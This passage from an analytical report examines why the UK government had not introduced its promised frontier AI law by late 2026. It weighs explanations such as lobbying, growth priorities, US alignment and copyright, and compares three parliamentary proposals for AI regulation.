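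Others worried that a small team would neglect some risks. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, urged the Commission not to put all its enforcement resources into cybersecurity and loss of control. The Act's duties for general-purpose models also cover threats to fundamental rights, which will get less attention if the office focuses on the risks that make the news. The Act's separate protections against discrimination by high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027.

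## Why the United Kingdom's promised frontier AI law has not arrived

UK ministers promised a frontier AI law in 2024 but had still not introduced one by December 2026. This delay is harder to explain than the EU's postponement of part of an existing law, because there is no published draft to compare with companies' requests and no start date to postpone. A government can also delay a promised law without announcing a decision, which leaves few documents.

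### From a manifesto promise to no bill

The Labour Party won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, quotes this line and notes that the government had introduced no legislation on the subject by October 2026.

The promise weakened within weeks. At the start of each parliamentary session, the monarch reads out the government's plans in the King's Speech. In the July 2024 speech, the King said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, which committed them to very little.

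Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*, an opinion article from spring 2026, reports that a draft bill was supposed to be ready at the end of 2024 and that ministers signalled a consultation in late autumn 2025, but that neither had appeared. Its author was sponsoring a separate AI bill and was impatient for a law, but the Library briefing confirms that the government never introduced a bill of its own. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill either.

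Ministers may have done more work in private. The Guardian reported in September 2026 that Keir Starmer's government had explored making pre-release tests compulsory. If so, officials had at least considered the hardest part of such a law, though nobody has published a draft. According to Computer Weekly, the government had also indicated that frontier AI, like copyright and chatbots, would need new primary legislation.

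Parliament did give ministers one relevant power. Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, they can make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content. Rough found that they had not used this power by October. Because it is mainly aimed at illegal content, it may be a poor basis for compulsory tests of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

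### A new prime minister and no technology department

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in his first week. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, reported the official reasoning that technology underlies every industry and public service and so belongs across government. Several AI functions went to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gained the right to attend Cabinet.

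The change could help a future bill, since a Cabinet minister can argue for parliamentary time, but it also disrupted the officials who would have to write it. In July, members of the House of Lords put an urgent question to the government about its AI funding and strategy (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). Seven weeks later, ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*).

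AI also wasn't an early priority for Burnham. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times' view that AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office. He had campaigned on other issues, such as the cost of living and social care.

### What could have held the bill back

Of the possible explanations for the delay, company lobbying has the least public evidence, partly because British disclosure rules reveal little. The statutory register covers consultant lobbyists but not a company's own staff. Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings but usually describe the subject in a few words, so if a developer had asked a minister to drop the bill, the record might mention only a discussion of AI.

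The publicly known contacts between the government and AI companies do little to explain the delay. Burnham spoke to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on 28 November 2026 and planned to speak to OpenAI's Sam Altman. According to 10 Downing Street, he pressed Amodei and Hassabis on the pace of progress and on what governments should do. Those calls came almost two years after the draft was due, so they can't have caused its absence. The Week quotes a Politico journalist as saying that Narayan had kept his "good standing with the tech industry", but an AI minister would need that anyway to protect the British institute's access to models.

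Lobbying may have stopped the bill, but this has not been proven. Proving it would require evidence of what companies asked for in late 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's September 2026 call for mandatory rules doesn't show what it asked for then, because a company's position can change a great deal in two years.

The wish for growth and investment is a better supported explanation, since ministers stated it openly. On 29 January 2025, a few weeks after the draft was due, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, described a "bold new AI blueprint to accelerate growth" in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025). In December 2025, a minister told the Commons that the government wanted its AI laws to "balance growth and safety" (reprinted by Parallel Parliament, 2025). The same debate covered a sovereign AI unit with almost £500 million to invest in British companies.

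These statements show that growth was a priority when the government missed its dates, but not that ministers dropped the bill for that reason. A law aimed at a handful of developers would not have applied to most British start-ups, so it would not necessarily have conflicted with the growth plan. Ministers may still have feared that one of those developers would open its next office or data centre abroad.

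A related explanation is that Britain wanted to stay close to Washington. Donald Trump won the US election in November 2024 and repealed President Biden's AI order the following January, and the British draft did not appear in between. In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing unnamed Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the new administration. The government removed the word "safety" from the institute's name the same month. Apart from the unnamed sources, only the timing supports this explanation, which fits early 2025 better than the later delays. By June 2026, the White House was itself restricting models and asking developers for early access.

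Copyright may also have slowed the bill. AI companies want to train models on books, music and pictures without negotiating with every owner, and the government at first favoured letting them do so unless an owner opted out. Its dispute with the creative industries over this dominated the last stages of a data bill in 2025, as the two Houses sent the bill back and forth, according to Mondaq. That June, the Guardian reported that Kyle planned one "comprehensive" bill covering both safety and copyright, which would delay the fairly narrow safety rules for frontier models by at least a year.

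In March 2026 the government said it no longer preferred the opt-out plan, and it repeated this in its reply to a Lords committee (described in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*). Yet the King's Speech in May contained no AI bill. The copyright dispute could still have been delaying one, because the government had abandoned one policy without choosing a replacement. But by then the dispute was a less convincing reason for holding back safety rules, because ministers could have separated the two subjects.

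The change of prime minister came too late to explain most of the delay. Starmer's government promised the law, missed the date for the draft and wrote the May 2026 King's Speech. Burnham's reorganisation may have slowed things since July, but again the only evidence is the timing. The best-supported explanation for the first delay is the government's wish for growth and good relations with Washington, though the evidence for it comes from general statements and unnamed sources.

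### How the parliamentary calendar matters

Canada's government did introduce an AI bill, but Parliament never passed it. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a larger bill from June 2022, would have put duties on companies that build or run "high-impact" AI systems. A House of Commons committee was still working on it in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued. Prorogation ends a session and any unfinished government bills, so the AI rules lapsed without being voted down. The bill was already in difficulty by then and had moved slowly because many people disliked its contents.

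The British bill never got that far, but the parliamentary calendar will affect any new attempt. The current session began in May 2026, and Mondaq does not expect another King's Speech before late 2027. A bill announced then would come more than three years after the original promise. Parliament would need months to pass it, and companies would probably get time to prepare. Ministers don't have to wait for a King's Speech, because they can introduce a bill mid-session if they want one badly enough.

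### Three calls for a law in autumn 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents renewed debate in Parliament about a frontier AI law. The table compares the three main proposals that followed, drawing on ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, Mondaq, and the Society for Computers & Law.

| | Joint Committee on Human Rights, September | Alex Sobel's bill | Commons business committee, November |
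|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Harm to people's rights from any kind of AI | Superintelligence | Frontier AI |
| Main rule | Heavier duties for riskier systems, and a ban on some uses | A ban on developing, deploying or operating it | Safety duties that begin during development |
| Who would act | One independent AI body | The government | A new regulator, separate from the British institute |
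| Powers | Codes of practice and sanctions | Monitor and restrict "precursors" of superintelligence | Pause training and testing, block a release, suspend a service |

The Joint Committee's plan is the broadest. It would require everyone in the supply chain to check for unacceptable risks to human rights, with duties that depend on their role, and would ban uses such as subliminal techniques. This would address the concerns about bias and discrimination that ministers removed from the institute's scope in 2025. But a law covering recruitment software, police cameras and frontier models would take a long time to write, and ministers have already struggled with a narrower one.

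Sobel, a Labour MP, chairs the Joint Committee and also introduced the bill on superintelligence, so the two proposals aren't fully independent signs of concern. More than 70 MPs and peers have backed a ban, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. That is roughly one in 20 members of the two Houses. Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, one introduced by a member who is not a minister. Such bills rarely become law without government support, which this one lacks. Its second reading, the first main debate, was scheduled for 13 November.

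The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system capable of causing serious damage to the security of the UK. This definition avoids an argument about how to measure intelligence, but it could cover systems that nobody would call superintelligent. An existing model that is good at cyberattacks might meet it.

The November report is the closest to the law Labour promised. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees about the safety concerns that led them to leave. Members then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and questioned the British institute and government officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

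The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to obtain a model, require an incident report or stop a release. AI companies told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that each company used its own safety threshold and judged for itself whether its models met it. Seven of the committee's 11 members are Labour MPs, including its chair, Liam Byrne, so ministers can't easily dismiss the report as an opposition attack.

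Under its plan, ministers would decide which risks society should accept and would answer to Parliament for that choice. The institute would advise them, and the new regulator would enforce the limits. Suppose the institute found that a new model could help someone attack a hospital's computers, and the developer disagreed. At present, the developer could release the model anyway. Under the plan, the regulator could order an independent check of the developer's claims and delay the release until it had the result. If the developer later made the model much more capable, the model would have to be assessed again.

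A British regulator could use these powers to suspend a service sold in Britain, but it would struggle to use them to pause training in California. The committee recognised that most developers of the leading models are based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction, so it also wants an international convention on AI safety. The new regulator would also have to compete with the institute for technical staff.

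### The government's reply and the case for waiting

In August, Narayan told Reuters that Britain would consider regulation if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public. He said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Weeks later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute. That looked like the kind of failure he had described, but the government had never said how it would judge such a failure, and it didn't announce a bill.

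Narayan instead said at the Labour Party's autumn conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who said Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer can train on material it owns or has licensed, and one that uses other material will usually be sued by the owners rather than prosecuted. Narayan's argument also doesn't address the main problem, because the models that worry Parliament are trained abroad and sold in Britain.

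The government made a stronger argument in September, when it rejected an emergency "kill switch" proposed by Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that blocking models in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. This is true of an AI agent that attacks British computers from another country, but it is less persuasive as an objection to all regulation, because Britain can still set conditions for companies that want to sell there. Officials said they were exploring "targeted interventions" but did not describe any.

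Waiting has had some advantages. A law written in 2024 would probably have concentrated on testing finished models before release. The Hugging Face attack began inside a company's own tests, and the committee's proposals now include controls on training and internal use. Britain can also watch how the EU's AI Office uses its new powers before creating its own regulator. But the technology will keep changing, so there will always be a reason to wait. In 2024, Parliament could have required companies to report serious incidents and added other duties later.

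By the end of November, Burnham had partly moved towards the critics' position, acknowledging that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and published a letter in which the British institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. IBTimes UK reported that the institute also said it was "highly uncertain" about the pace. The letter followed a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that the government was treating as AI-enabled, though investigators had not established who was responsible.

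Burnham wants developers to report incidents quickly and independent experts to check how they manage risks. He proposed both measures as part of an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to secure at a G20 summit in November 2027. The business committee wants both written into British law, and had warned less than two weeks before his proposal that international talks must not delay protections at home. It gave ministers three months to publish their aims for the G20 presidency. The government would normally reply to the committee's whole report by January 2027.

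Burnham did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. It tightens security rules for services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These rules should make Britain harder to attack, but they would not require a developer to let the British institute test a model.
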